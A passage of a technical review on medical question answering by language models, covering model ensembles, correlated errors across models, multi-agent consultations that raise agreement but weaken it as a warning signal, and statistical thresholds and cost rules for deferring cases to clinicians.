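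The researchers ran 34 open models locally, ranging from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. When answering from memory, the models averaged 73.5% accuracy and chose a high-risk wrong option on 12.0% of the questions. The researchers based confidence on how often a model's repeated answers to the same question agreed, usually across 20 samples. On 8.0% of the questions, the models made a high-risk error with at least 80% confidence, which the researchers call dangerous overconfidence. Average confidence was 94.9% on right answers and 87.8% on high-risk errors.

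Giving the models a short explanation written by a radiologist who knew the answer raised average accuracy to 94.1% and cut high-risk errors to 2.6%. No hospital could supply such an explanation for a new case, so these figures are an upper limit on what good evidence could achieve. When the models instead received passages retrieved from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, accuracy was 76.0% and high-risk errors fell to 9.6%.

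Self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over repeated samples, helped little. In eight models answering from memory, it raised accuracy from 79.3% to 80.0% and reduced high-risk errors from 9.4% to 9.1%. The rate of dangerous overconfidence, meaning high-risk errors with high agreement among the samples, was 6.9%, or roughly three-quarters of the remaining high-risk errors.

Wind and colleagues then built four ensembles of three models each, chosen before the analysis. The results without any added evidence were:

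| Ensemble | Members' accuracy | Accuracy of the vote | High-risk errors, vote (best member) | All three chose the same wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized models from three developers | 79.9%, 86.9%, 86.4% | 86.5% | 4.5% (5.0%) | 4.5% |
| Large models from three developers | 79.9%, 82.9%, 88.4% | 85.5% | 7.5% (5.5%) | 7.0% |
| Three sizes of Qwen3 | 68.9%, 78.9%, 79.9% | 80.0% | 8.0% (8.0%) | 7.5% |
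| Mixed sizes and developers | 70.1%, 79.9%, 82.9% | 80.0% | 9.5% (7.5%) | 4.5% |

All four ensembles easily beat the 34-model average of 73.5%, but that average includes some tiny models. They beat the average of their own members by about 2.6 percentage points. Wind and colleagues also tested the ensembles with retrieved passages and with the radiologist's explanation plus a distracting sentence. Over all 12 combinations of ensemble and condition, the ensembles were on average 0.9 points less accurate than their best member, and their rate of high-risk errors was 0.8 points higher.

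The mid-sized ensemble was the safest of the four, but shared errors still removed most of the benefit of combining models. Its three members were wrong on 20.1%, 13.1% and 13.6% of the questions. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 93.6% of the time instead of 86.5%, and all three would have been wrong together on about 0.36% of the questions (0.201 × 0.131 × 0.136), or less than one question in 200. All three actually chose the same wrong option on 4.5%, or nine questions.

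The comparison with the best member is somewhat unfair to ensembles. Wind and colleagues picked the best member after seeing the results, and did so separately for each measure, so the most accurate member and the least overconfident one could be different models. A hospital would have to choose one model in advance. The researchers also measured confidence differently for ensembles. A single model needed at least 18 or 19 matching answers out of 20 to reach a confidence of 0.80, while an ensemble needed an average of just above 16, because its confidence was the average of its members' shares of matching answers. This difference may partly explain why the ensembles' rate of dangerous overconfidence was on average 1.7 points higher than the best member's.

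More importantly, that average ignores whether the models agree. If three models were each sure of a different answer, the ensemble would still count as highly confident, although a hospital would surely treat the split as a warning. The published figures for the mid-sized ensemble allow a rough estimate of how useful that warning would be. The three models must have agreed on between about 151 and 169 of the 200 questions, and nine of those unanimous answers were wrong. The remaining 31 to 49 questions contained about 18 of the vote's 27 errors. A doctor who reviewed every split vote would therefore have seen about two-thirds of the errors by checking 16% to 24% of the cases, but not the other third, where all three models gave the same wrong answer.

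High-risk errors were also concentrated in a few questions, like the traps in the earlier example. When the models answered from memory, 15 of the 200 questions accounted for about 46% of all high-risk errors. On the worst question, all 34 models were wrong and 33 chose a high-risk option, so adding more models from this group would not have helped.

### Studies that favour ensembles

Barabucci, Shia and colleagues (2024) made the strongest early case for ensembles in *Combining Insights From Multiple Large Language Models Improves Diagnostic Accuracy*. They gave 200 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform for physicians, to four models that are now long outdated: GPT-4, PaLM 2, Llama 2 and Cohere Command. Each model ranked up to five diagnoses. A program merged synonyms and gave each diagnosis one point for first place, half a point for second, a third for third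 and so on. It then added the points across models and kept the five diagnoses with the highest totals.

Suppose one model puts pulmonary embolism first and pneumonia second, another puts pneumonia first and pulmonary embolism third, and a third puts pericarditis first and pulmonary embolism second. Pulmonary embolism wins, although only one model ranked it first, because it gets 1 + 1/3 + 1/2, or 1.83 points, while pneumonia gets 1.5 and pericarditis gets 1.

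Barabucci and colleagues counted a case as correct if the right diagnosis appeared anywhere in the final list of five. Single models averaged 59.0%, pairs 69.1%, trios 75.3% and all four together 78.0%. GPT-4 alone scored 72.0%, a fairer baseline than the single-model average, and the four-model list beat it by six percentage points, or 12 cases. The best trio scored 79.0% and included Command, which scored only 39.5% by itself. Even a poor model can add a diagnosis that the others missed or decide between two close candidates.

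Barabucci and colleagues suggest that the gain arises because many models give the same good answers, while an invented answer comes from a single model. But they did not measure confidence or how often all four models left out the right diagnosis. Judging a list of five diagnoses is also lenient, since a pooled list can include the right diagnosis without ranking it first. Zöller and colleagues later compared ensembles of models alone with groups that also included physicians.

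Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Synergy for Ensemble Learning in Medical Question Answering*, tried to learn the weights from data. They used four small open models and based each model's weight adjustment on its error rate, *E*, on training questions:

$$\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1-E}{E}$$

This is half the log-odds weight given earlier. The program adjusted the weights repeatedly until accuracy stabilized. In a second version, it sorted the questions into groups with similar wording and meaning, then learned separate weights for each group. A model that was good at short factual questions could then count for more on those and less on detailed patient histories.

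Compared with the best single member, the second version raised accuracy from 32.0% to 38.0% on Indian medical entrance questions, from 95.3% to 96.4% on questions about research abstracts, and from 37.3% to 38.1% on American licensing questions. The simpler version gained 3.8 points on the first set, 0.9 on the second and nothing on the third. These gains are real but are little evidence about strong models. In the same researchers' preliminary test of 200 entrance questions, GPT-4 alone scored 71%, nearly twice the ensemble's score on the full test. The formula also suits yes-or-no questions better than the entrance and licensing questions. It gives a negative adjustment to any model that is wrong more than half the time, as all four were on both examinations.

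Later comparisons with stronger models have found smaller gains or none:

- In *From Small to Large* (2026), a vote among 12 models was right on 88.0% of medical questions, compared with 88.3% for the best single model. Even the best possible committee, chosen with the answers in hand, reached only 89.4%.
- *Let Large Language Models Judge Each Other* (2026) reports 78.9% for its best three-model vote and 77.7% for its best model.
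- In *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models on European Gastroenterology Board-Style Questions*, the most common of 25 answers from five models was right 84.2% of the time, compared with 84.0% for o1 alone.

### Stricter agreement and the cases it leaves open

An ensemble can also withhold an answer unless enough members agree, which makes agreement a confidence score for selective prediction. Courvoisier, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond human gold standards*, tested this on 1,020 abstracts of clinical trials in rheumatology. Eight small open models had to decide whether each trial tested a drug and to extract the number of patients. The researchers tried every possible combination of three to seven models. For the drug question, the median results were:

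| Agreement required | Abstracts answered | Accuracy on those | Wrong answers per 1,000 abstracts | Left for a person per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 models | 99.8% | 92.9% | about 71 | 2 |
| 3 of 4 models | 91.8% | 96.2% | about 35 | 82 |
| 4 of 5 models | 86.6% | 97.8% | about 19 | 134 |
| 3 of 3 models | 76.1% | 98.2% | about 14 | 239 |

Requiring all three models to agree, rather than just two, removed about four-fifths of the wrong answers but left almost a quarter of the abstracts for a person to review. This is an attractive tradeoff for a literature review. The choice of models hardly affected the accuracy of the accepted answers, because combinations with weaker models agreed less often.

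Courvoisier and colleagues attribute the result to different models making different mistakes, but their data contain many shared errors. On 88 abstracts, at least four of the eight models contradicted the human reviewers' answer to the drug question. A fourth reviewer, who could read the models' explanations, sided with the models on 38 of these abstracts. On the other 50, about 5% of all the abstracts, at least four models made the same mistake. The reviewer didn't recheck abstracts where the models and the humans agreed, so any errors they shared still counted as correct.

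Extracting a fact from a page is easier than making a diagnosis, but different models can still make the same mistakes. In *A Semi-Automated Annotation Workflow for Paediatric Histopathology Reports Using Small Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.2 gave the same wrong value for 14.0% of about 3,600 items.

On hard questions, most unanimous answers can be wrong. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) compared eight candidate answers per question, apparently drawn from one underlying model at a time, so it tests self-consistency more than ensembling. On a common set of licensing questions, 13.4% of the unanimous answers were wrong. On MedXpertQA, a much harder set, all eight answers agreed on 29% of the questions, and 79.0% of those unanimous answers were wrong. A hospital that had set its agreement rule using the easier questions would have badly underestimated the error rate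 on the harder ones.

The same study tried to find wrong unanimous answers by asking the models again and showing them retrieved evidence against their answer. Across three sets of questions, the majority answer changed in 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong cases and in only 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. The difference is useful, but in every set the majority answer stayed the same in at least 73% of the wrong cases.

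None of the four main studies measured whether an ensemble's agreement was calibrated. Barabucci et al. and Yang et al. reported only accuracy, Courvoisier et al. reported accuracy and coverage, and Wind et al. counted confident harmful errors. *Multi-LLM Collaboration for Medication Recommendation* (2025) reports "calibration" but uses the word to mean how closely the models in an ensemble agree, so three models that always made the same mistake would count as perfectly calibrated.

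### Why models make the same mistakes

Two models can miss the same question, and they can also choose the same wrong answer to it. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models that were both wrong chose the same answer, using general-knowledge questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and four options per question, they did so 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the other, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choice.

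Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, as did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even after accounting for those traits. On the 71-model leaderboard, two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on about 13 percentage points more of their shared errors. Coming from the same company added only about two points. This is a problem for ensembles, because the models most worth including are also among the most likely to make the same mistakes.

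A legal benchmark shows the same pattern in newer models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. The vote counted every model equally, including the weakest, which scored 57.7%, so weighting might have closed part of the gap.

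Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and conclude that the models collectively "know" the answer. But at least one of fifteen random guessers would be right on 98.7% of four-option questions, so the figure is weak evidence for that conclusion.

These studies measure shared errors but can't fully explain them. A likely cause is that developers train their models on much of the same public text, so the models pick up the same misconceptions and outdated advice. The questions also contribute. Among the hardest legal questions, some referred to a document that the models hadn't received, one concerned a court ruling too recent for their training data, and one contained an error. In the radiology question about the newborn, one supposedly wrong option was a variant of "congenital pulmonary venolobar syndrome", which is another name for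 scimitar syndrome. Some shared errors in benchmarks may therefore be reasonable answers to bad questions. Others resemble errors that can happen on the ward, where a missing test result can mislead every model at once.

Stronger models make fewer errors, but they still make many of the same ones. *Benchmarking the performance of large language models on medical genetics questions* tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on 233 questions, and they made five, eight and nine errors respectively. Although the study concludes that the models' error patterns diverge, its significance tests imply that GPT-5.1 shared four of its five errors with Claude and four with Gemini. All three must therefore have missed at least three of the same questions, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. A majority vote could have corrected at most one of GPT-5.1's errors.

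### Does mixing model families help?

Combining models from different developers is sensible, but the benefit is inconsistent. In the radiology test, the three Qwen3 models chose the same wrong option on 7.5% of the questions when they answered from memory, compared with 4.5% for the mixed ensemble. With retrieved passages, the rates were 5.5% for the Qwen3 models and 6.0% for the mixed ensemble. The three large models came from different developers but still failed together on 7.0% of the questions from memory and 9.0% with retrieval. The test had only 200 questions, so a difference of one or two percentage points represents two to four questions and could easily be due to chance.

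Retrieval may make different models' answers more alike, because they all read the same passages. The large-model ensemble's accuracy rose from 85.5% to 87.0% with retrieval, but its unanimous errors also became more common. Giving each model separate sources might reduce this problem, but Wind and colleagues gave every model the same passages, so they did not test this.

The models in an ensemble also need to be accurate, not just different from one another. The mixed radiology ensemble had one of the lowest rates of unanimous error but the highest rate of high-risk error, at 9.5%. Its weakest member, Llama 3 8B, was right only 70.1% of the time. In *BioEVAL* (2026), a test of 21 models on bioengineering questions, the models with the most distinctive errors were too inaccurate to be much use in a vote. In the legal test, the models' answers clustered more by ability than by company, and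 Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer to Gemini's than to Claude Sonnet 4.5's. A hospital would do better to choose models by how often they fail together on its own cases than by who developed them.

### Cost, delay and privacy

Three models of similar size need about three times the computation of one. If they run at the same time, the ensemble has to wait for the slowest model. In the radiology test, models with 10 to 29 billion parameters took about six seconds per question on average, while those with at least 300 billion took about 54 seconds, so adding one very large model could slow the ensemble. Yang and colleagues report 6 to 12 seconds per question for their ensembles, compared with one or two seconds for a single model.

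Small models can make an ensemble practical to run. The ones in the rheumatology study each needed 16 to 23 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with about 145 for a model with 70 billion parameters. Three of them would fit in less than half the memory of the large one.

Privacy also favours models that a hospital can run itself. An ensemble of three commercial models may send the same patient's record to three outside companies, each with its own contract, storage rules and security risks. Running open models locally avoids this but excludes the strongest closed ones. However, an ensemble makes a hospital less dependent on a single supplier. In the 2024 study, the three models other than GPT-4 together reached 70.0%, close to GPT-4's 72.0%.

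To save money, *From Small to Large* suggests consulting a second model only when the first is uncertain. This works for errors the first model is unsure about but leaves its confident errors unchecked, and those are the main reason to want a second opinion. To catch them, a hospital would have to check confident answers too, perhaps starting with the decisions where a mistake would do the most harm.

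*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes a check for confident errors. A second model processes the first model's answer, and the answer is scored by how improbable its wording is under the second model. A high score suggests a mistake, even if the first model was confident. But if both models have learned the same misconception, the second model will also give the wrong answer a high probability, and the score will stay low.

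## What happens to agreement when models consult one another?

When models consult one another before settling on an answer, a good argument from one can correct the others' mistakes, which a simple vote does not allow. In most tests, the models agree more often after consulting but are about as accurate as a simple vote. Their final agreement is therefore a much poorer guide to which answers are wrong than their votes before consulting.

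### How a consultation works

In *MedAgents*, Tang, Zou and colleagues (2023) presented what they believed was the first system of this kind in medicine. It imitates a hospital meeting at which specialists discuss a difficult case. The specialists, called agents, are copies of one language model, each prompted to play a role such as "cardiologist".

A typical consultation has five steps:

1. The model lists the specialties that are relevant to the question.
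2. Each agent analyses the question separately and states an answer.
3. The model, now acting as coordinator, condenses the analyses into a short report.
4. Each agent reads the report and either keeps or changes its answer.
5. A final call to the model turns the revised positions into one answer.

MedAgents handles the fourth step a little differently. The agents vote yes or no on the report itself, those voting no propose changes, and the model rewrites the report. This continues until every agent approves or the system has made five attempts. Because unanimous approval ends the discussion, it can't also count as evidence that the answer is right.

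Tang and colleagues give the example of a 66-year-old man with a past heart attack, recurrent stomach ulcers and a possible lung tumor. A cardiologist, a radiologist and a surgeon would each notice different risks in his treatment. They hoped that assigning these roles would bring out medical knowledge that the model has but does not use when it answers directly.

With GPT-4, MedAgents averaged 86.7% across nine sets of medical questions. Self-consistency with five samples averaged 83.0%, or 85.4% when the prompt included worked examples. But most of the benefit came before the agents read the shared report. In a breakdown on American licensing questions, a single model reasoning step by step got 55% right. Separate specialist analyses raised this to 62%, the summary raised it to 65%, and the discussion raised it to 67%, a final gain of about six questions in a sample of 300.

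### Votes before and after the discussion

Tang and colleagues judged the consultation by its accuracy. Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, asked whether agreement among the agents still showed which answers were reliable. They reduced the protocol to three agents and one round, which takes nine calls to the model, and recorded each agent's answer before and after it read the report.

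The researchers ran three open models on 1,272 American licensing questions from MedQA and 2,000 questions from VM14K, a Vietnamese set. Each pair of figures in the table gives the value before and after consultation. AUROC measures how well agreement among the three votes separated right final answers from wrong ones.

| Model and questions | Unanimous votes | Unanimous and wrong, share of all questions | AUROC of agreement |
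|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, American | 81% → 97% | 8% → 15% | 0.69 → 0.54 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, American | 90% → 96% | 5% → 8% | 0.68 → 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, American | 56% → 84% | 11% → 24% | 0.67 → 0.57 |
| Qwen3-32B, Vietnamese | 72% → 95% | 15% → 26% | 0.65 → 0.54 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Vietnamese | 79% → 91% | 19% → 26% | 0.63 → 0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Vietnamese | 41% → 65% | 15% → 30% | 0.62 → 0.56 |

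In every row the agents became unanimous more often, and more of their unanimous answers were wrong. The AUROC fell from a modest 0.62–0.69 to 0.54–0.57, not far above chance.

With Qwen3-32B on the American questions, about 167 of every 1,000 final answers were wrong. If a clinician reviewed the 200 answers with the least agreement before consultation, about 85 of them would be wrong. Only about 43 would be wrong if the clinician instead reviewed the 200 with the least agreement after consultation, and about 33 if the 200 were chosen at random.

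A unanimous final vote also doesn't show whether the three agents agreed from the start or first split two to one. Among American questions that ended in a unanimous vote, the answer was right 81% to 94% of the time, depending on the model, when the agents had agreed from the start, but only 58% to 63% of the time when they had first split. On the Vietnamese questions, the ranges were 67% to 80% and 42% to 51%.

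### Why the warning disappears

The agents moved towards the majority almost regardless of who was right. When two agents shared a wrong answer and the third had the correct one, the third switched to the wrong answer in 59% to 72% of cases. Dissenting agents with a wrong answer switched only slightly more often, in 63% to 78% of cases. When exactly one of the three agents was right at the start, the final answer was wrong 65% to 78% of the time.

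A hypothetical set of 100 questions shows why consultation destroys the signal in agents' agreement. Suppose three agents initially agree on 80 questions and are right on 72 of them. They split two to one on the other 20, where the majority is right on 12 and wrong on eight. The lone dissenter is right on six of those eight. The system always adopts the majority's answer, so it makes 16 errors whatever the dissenters do.

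| | Unanimous votes | Unanimous and wrong | Errors among the split votes | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before consultation | 80 | 8 | 8 of 20 | 0.68 |
| Three in four dissenters switch, right or wrong | 95 | 14 | 2 of 5 | 0.54 |
| Only wrong dissenters switch | 94 | 10 | 6 of 6 | 0.69 |

The agents agree about equally often in the last two rows, but the agreement means something different in each. If dissenters switch whether or not they are right, only two of the 16 errors still come with a visible disagreement. If only the dissenters who are wrong switch, every remaining disagreement marks an error.

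Nguyen and colleagues made the same comparison with their recorded votes. For the questions that had split two to one, they simulated the second vote 200 times under different rules. When all dissenters switched at the same rate, the AUROC was 0.54 to 0.57, similar to the real values. When only wrong dissenters switched, and the agents ended up about as unanimous as before, the AUROC was 0.61 to 0.68. Convergence itself therefore does no harm as long as agents with the right answer keep it.

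One possible explanation is that every agent learns from the report which answer most of the others chose. The researchers tested this by removing the report and letting the agents read one another's full analyses, but the AUROC still fell from 0.63 to 0.55.

Consultation also made unanimous answers less reliable in a group of three different models. Before consultation, the models agreed on only 40% of the Vietnamese questions, but 86% of those unanimous answers were right. Afterwards they agreed on 79%, but only 74% of the unanimous answers were right. Most of the new agreement came from the smallest model. Reading the others' work raised its accuracy from 48% to 63%, but its vote was no longer much of an independent check.

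The same effects appeared when the researchers ran two of the models on all 11,094 four-option Vietnamese questions, and in each of the 30 specialties with enough questions to analyse. But all the questions were examination questions, and the models were fairly small by current standards. The researchers also switched off Qwen's reasoning mode, which normally lets it work through a question at length before answering.

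### Tests with newer models

In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) report the closest replication with stronger models. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B debate multiple-choice questions with ten options in eight subjects. The models first answered separately. Then, three times, each model read a summary of the others' reasoning and confidence and answered again.

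In the health category, the models initially disagreed on 145 of 409 test questions, and 46 of those ended in a unanimous wrong answer by the last round. Of the 264 questions on which the models agreed at the start, 21 ended in a unanimous wrong answer. So about 8% of the answers were wrong when the models agreed immediately, compared with about a third when debate produced the agreement. This is the same pattern Nguyen and colleagues found, with newer models from three developers.

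Wang and colleagues tried to recover the lost uncertainty by averaging the probabilities that the three models stated for each option. Their system keeps every option whose average passes a threshold, set so that the right answer should be among those kept about 95% of the time. If only one option is left, the system answers. Otherwise, it refers the case to a person. In the health category, it referred 59 of the 67 unanimous errors, but also about 232 of the 335 correct unanimous answers. Across all eight subjects, simple thresholds on the averaged probabilities caught nearly as many errors as this method.

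In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied how agents behave during discussion. They ran six medical consultation systems on 14,400 cases, using models including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini-3-Flash, and had an automated auditor check the transcripts for ten kinds of failure. In 98% of cases, at least one agent repeated its earlier view instead of going back to the evidence. In 29%, the system accepted a claim because of the role of the agent that made it.

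In one case, an agent acting as radiologist correctly identified enlarged ventricles in a brain scan, but the system kept the majority's reading that they were normal. A wrong majority overrode a correct minority in this way in 5% of all cases. The rate was about 4% when the system first combined the agents' views and 17% to 19% in later rounds. Part of that increase may reflect harder cases, since easy ones are likely to be settled early.

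Agreement on an answer can conceal disagreement about the reasons. In one case, three agents chose the same option but used incompatible rules for staging cancer in the lymph nodes, and the coordinator dismissed the conflict as a difference in terminology. Medical experts checked 200 failures that the auditor had flagged and rejected 48, so the reported failure rates are probably somewhat too high.

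The best recent evidence for consultation concerns the quality of written advice. In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They scored the reports using a language model they had calibrated against physicians' ratings. The consultation's final report scored higher than the main specialist's initial opinion on all five criteria that applied to both, with the largest gains in setting priorities, sticking to the facts of the case and reasoning coherently.

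The final report drew on several opinions while the initial one came from a single agent, so comparing the two doesn't measure how much the discussion added. Bokov and colleagues also did not test whether agreement between agents identified bad reports. GPT-5.6-Sol wrote the best reports and reached consensus in the fewest rounds, but a clinician can't infer from this comparison between models whether a quick consensus on a particular patient is more likely to be right.

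### Accuracy and cost compared with a simple vote

A consultation uses many more model calls than a single answer, so it is fairer to compare it with a vote that uses a similar amount of computation. Nguyen and colleagues compared their nine-call consultation with self-consistency, a vote over five samples. On the American questions, consultation was less accurate for all three models, by 0.9 to 4.4 percentage points, although the smallest difference could be due to chance. There was no clear difference on the Vietnamese questions. Consultation used 1.4 to 2.1 times as many tokens as self-consistency.

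Consultation also did little on the questions where it seemed most needed. When Qwen3-32B's agents split two to one on the American questions, the majority's initial answer was right 60.5% of the time, and the final answer after consultation was right 57.1% of the time. Self-consistency got 69.5% of the same questions right, though its samples used a higher temperature, which may account for part of its lead.

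Studies of general knowledge and reasoning tasks point the same way:

- *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 small models. Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 percentage points on tasks with room for improvement, but the advantage vanished against a majority vote over nine independent samples. Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens as the vote.
- In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), a majority vote was right on 76.2% of 4,900 questions before any discussion. Debate raised this to 77.35%, but so did asking each agent to reconsider its own answer without seeing the others. Debate used 57% more tokens.
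- *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that agents in teams of ten identical small models adopted the majority's answer in up to 85.5% of cases, and that correcting their own work in isolation gave better accuracy for the money.

Some of the evidence is positive. In tests by Wang and colleagues, debate followed by a majority vote was more accurate than a vote without debate. Zhu and colleagues found that some combinations of system, model and question set improved on a single model, but many did worse when the single model was already strong. Bokov and colleagues cite a large benchmark in which clinical agent systems were only moderately more accurate than single models but used over ten times the tokens and took more than twice as long.

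A hospital that still wants a consultation can limit it to disputed cases. Nguyen and colleagues found that stopping whenever the first three analyses agreed cut the average number of calls from nine to between 4.5 and 7 and changed accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. The system has already produced the first votes, so keeping them requires no extra calls. Ranking the answers by those votes gave an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.70, so a hospital could use them to choose cases for review even if it then held the consultation.

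### Testing a consensus that was there from the start

Saving the first votes doesn't help if the answers agree immediately and are all wrong. *Unanimously Wrong* studied this problem with a system that answers each question eight times. If the answers differ, the system retrieves documents about the points in dispute and tries again, until all eight agree or it reaches eight rounds. On MedQA, the small model Qwen3-8B gave eight matching answers in the first round on 746 questions and was wrong on 100 of them.

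Agreement at the end of the process had an AUROC of only 0.51. This is largely because the system keeps going until the answers match, so almost every question ends with the same score. The number of rounds needed to reach agreement was more informative. The error rate rose from 13.4% when the models agreed immediately to 58.2% when they agreed in the fourth round.

The researchers built a method called ProbeGuard that uses this history to decide when to withhold an answer. Its general score combines 34 measurements from the system's log, such as how often the leading answer changed and whether new searches kept returning the same documents. The score had an AUROC of 0.696 on MedQA, slightly better than the 0.677 for first-round agreement alone. ProbeGuard is more useful on the 746 questions with a unanimous first round, where the vote count is always the same and so can't separate right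 answers from wrong ones. It adds two checks for these questions.

One check is whether the eight explanations support one another. The researchers expected a correct answer to rest on the same medical mechanism each time, and a mistaken one to come with a different justification each time. A program takes the concluding claim from each explanation, and a second language model estimates the probability *e*ᵢⱼ that claim *i* implies claim *j*. With *N* explanations, the score is

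$$\text{coherence} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \min(e_{ij}, e_{ji})$$

Because the check takes the smaller of the two probabilities, a pair scores highly only if each claim implies the other. Its AUROC on MedQA was only 0.59. One of the paper's examples suggests why it is weak. A patient develops pneumonia after a week in hospital for a stroke, and all eight answers give *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, a common cause of pneumonia caught outside hospital, as the cause. The explanations all make the same mistake of leaving out the hospital stay, so they could easily look coherent.

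The other check tests the unanimous answer against retrieved counter-evidence. The model writes two to four search queries designed to challenge that answer, and the system retrieves up to eight documents. The model then answers the question eight more times with those documents in view. In the stroke case, the model searched for hospital-acquired infections, and all eight new answers were *Staphylococcus aureus*, which was correct, instead of the original answer.

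The documents themselves caused the majority answers to change. When the researchers told the model to reconsider but gave it no documents, none of the 746 majority answers changed. Unrelated documents changed 1% of the wrong majority answers. Even real counter-evidence changed only 14 of the 100 wrong answers.

ProbeGuard counts how many of the eight new answers stay the same, which is more informative than looking only at the majority. Combined with the coherence score, this count had an AUROC of 0.685 on the unanimous questions. The counter-evidence test took a median of 114 seconds per question, on top of the 72 seconds the system needed to answer.

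### Setting a threshold with a statistical guarantee

ProbeGuard still needs a cut-off for deciding which answers to withhold. It uses a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learn then Test*, which works with any model and any confidence score, however poor. The aim is to choose a threshold λ̂ for which

$$P\bigl(\text{risk}(\hat{\lambda}) \le \alpha\bigr) \ge 1 - \delta$$

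Risk here means selective risk, the error rate among answered cases. The hospital chooses α, the highest error rate it will accept, and δ, the highest probability it will accept of an unlucky calibration sample leading to a bad threshold.

The hospital first collects calibration cases with known answers and tries a series of thresholds on them. Suppose the system would answer *n* of these cases at a given threshold and get *E* of them wrong. The method calculates how likely such a low number of errors would be if the true error rate were exactly α:

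$$p = P\bigl(\text{Bin}(n, \alpha) \le E\bigr)$$

Bin(*n*, α) is the number of errors in *n* independent cases that each have a probability α of being wrong. If *p* is small enough, the true error rate is very probably below α, and the threshold passes. Testing more thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by luck, so the method divides δ by the number of tests. *Unanimously Wrong* set δ at 0.05 and ran 40 tests, 20 for questions whose answers were unanimous at once and 20 for those whose answers became unanimous later, so each *p* had to be at most 0.00125. Among the thresholds that pass, the system uses the one that lets it answer the most cases.

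This is a strict standard. If the system answers 200 calibration cases and the limit is 15%, the threshold passes only if at most 15 answers are wrong, an observed error rate of 7.5%. The guarantee holds even if the score ranks cases badly, but the system may then be able to answer few cases or none.

With a 15% limit, ProbeGuard answered 55.3% of the unanimous MedQA questions on average, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong. At these rates, it would answer about 413 of all 746 questions and get about 37 wrong. A clinician would review the other 333 and find about 63 errors, compared with about 45 in a random sample of the same size.

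The 15% limit was also generous, since the error rate on all the unanimous questions was 13.4%. Answering them all would probably have met the target, but the calibration sample was too small to prove it. No threshold passed at a 10% limit until the researchers increased the calibration set to 875 unanimous questions. Even then, the system could answer only 22% of the unanimous questions.

### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

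The guarantee assumes that calibration cases and future cases are independent draws from the same population. If a hospital calibrates the system on routine cases and then uses it on unusual ones, the guaranteed limit no longer applies. The method does not warn the hospital when this happens, and the system keeps using the old threshold while its error rate rises.

*Unanimously Wrong* set one threshold for all the unanimous MedQA questions, with an error limit of 15%. Among the answers the system gave, 19.1% were wrong in emergency medicine, compared with 4.0% in endocrinology. The emergency figure is imprecise because it comes from only 42 questions. But a department that saw only emergencies could exceed the limit even though the calibration was valid for the full mix of patients.

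When the researchers pooled calibration questions from MedQA with those from a second medical set, no threshold passed at any limit they tried. The two sets had different error rates, and the paper recommends calibrating separately for each domain and recalibrating when the mix of cases changes.

A separate calibration needs enough cases of its own. With the settings above and a limit of 15%, a threshold can pass only if the system answers at least 42 calibration cases, and if it answers exactly 42, all must be correct. In the emergency medicine group, 11 of the 42 unanimous answers were wrong.

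## When should a system hand a case to a clinician?

A certified threshold keeps errors below a limit that the hospital has to choose. The right limit depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the burden of a review, and on whether a clinician would do better on the same case. In practice, a model's stated confidence is often too high for a rule based on these factors to work. Rules learned from clinicians' past decisions have done better in breast and tuberculosis screening, but only in simulations.

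### Weighing an error against a review

Suppose a model's answer has a probability *p* of being right. A wrong answer has a cost *C*ₑ, which covers the harm to the patient, and a review has a cost *C*ᵣ, which covers the clinician's time and any delay. If the system answers by itself, its expected loss is (1 − *p*)*C*ₑ. If it defers and the clinician always gets the case right, the loss is *C*ᵣ. Deferral is better when

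$$(1-p)\,C_e > C_r, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p < 1 - \frac{C_r}{C_e}$$

If an error is weighted 50 times as heavily as a review, the system should hand over any case in which its confidence is below 1 − 1/50, or 98%. If an error is weighted only five times as heavily, the threshold is 80%.

The rule treats *p* as a true probability, so it can go badly wrong when confidence is miscalibrated. If a model marks 1,000 answers "98%" and that number is accurate, 20 of them are wrong. Those errors cost as much as 1,000 reviews, so the hospital breaks even. But if only 86% of the answers are right, 140 are wrong, and the errors cost as much as 7,000 reviews. The expected loss from following the rule is then seven times the cost of having a clinician check every answer.

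One confidence threshold may not be enough, because some mistakes are worse than others. If missing a tumor is 200 times as bad as having a clinician review a case, and a false alarm is five times as bad, the system needs 99.5% confidence to report "no tumor" but only 80% to report "tumor".

### Would the clinician do better?

Clinicians also make mistakes. If the clinician would be wrong with probability *h*, deferral costs *C*ᵣ + *hC*ₑ, and it is better only when

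$$(1-p) - h > \frac{C_r}{C_e}$$

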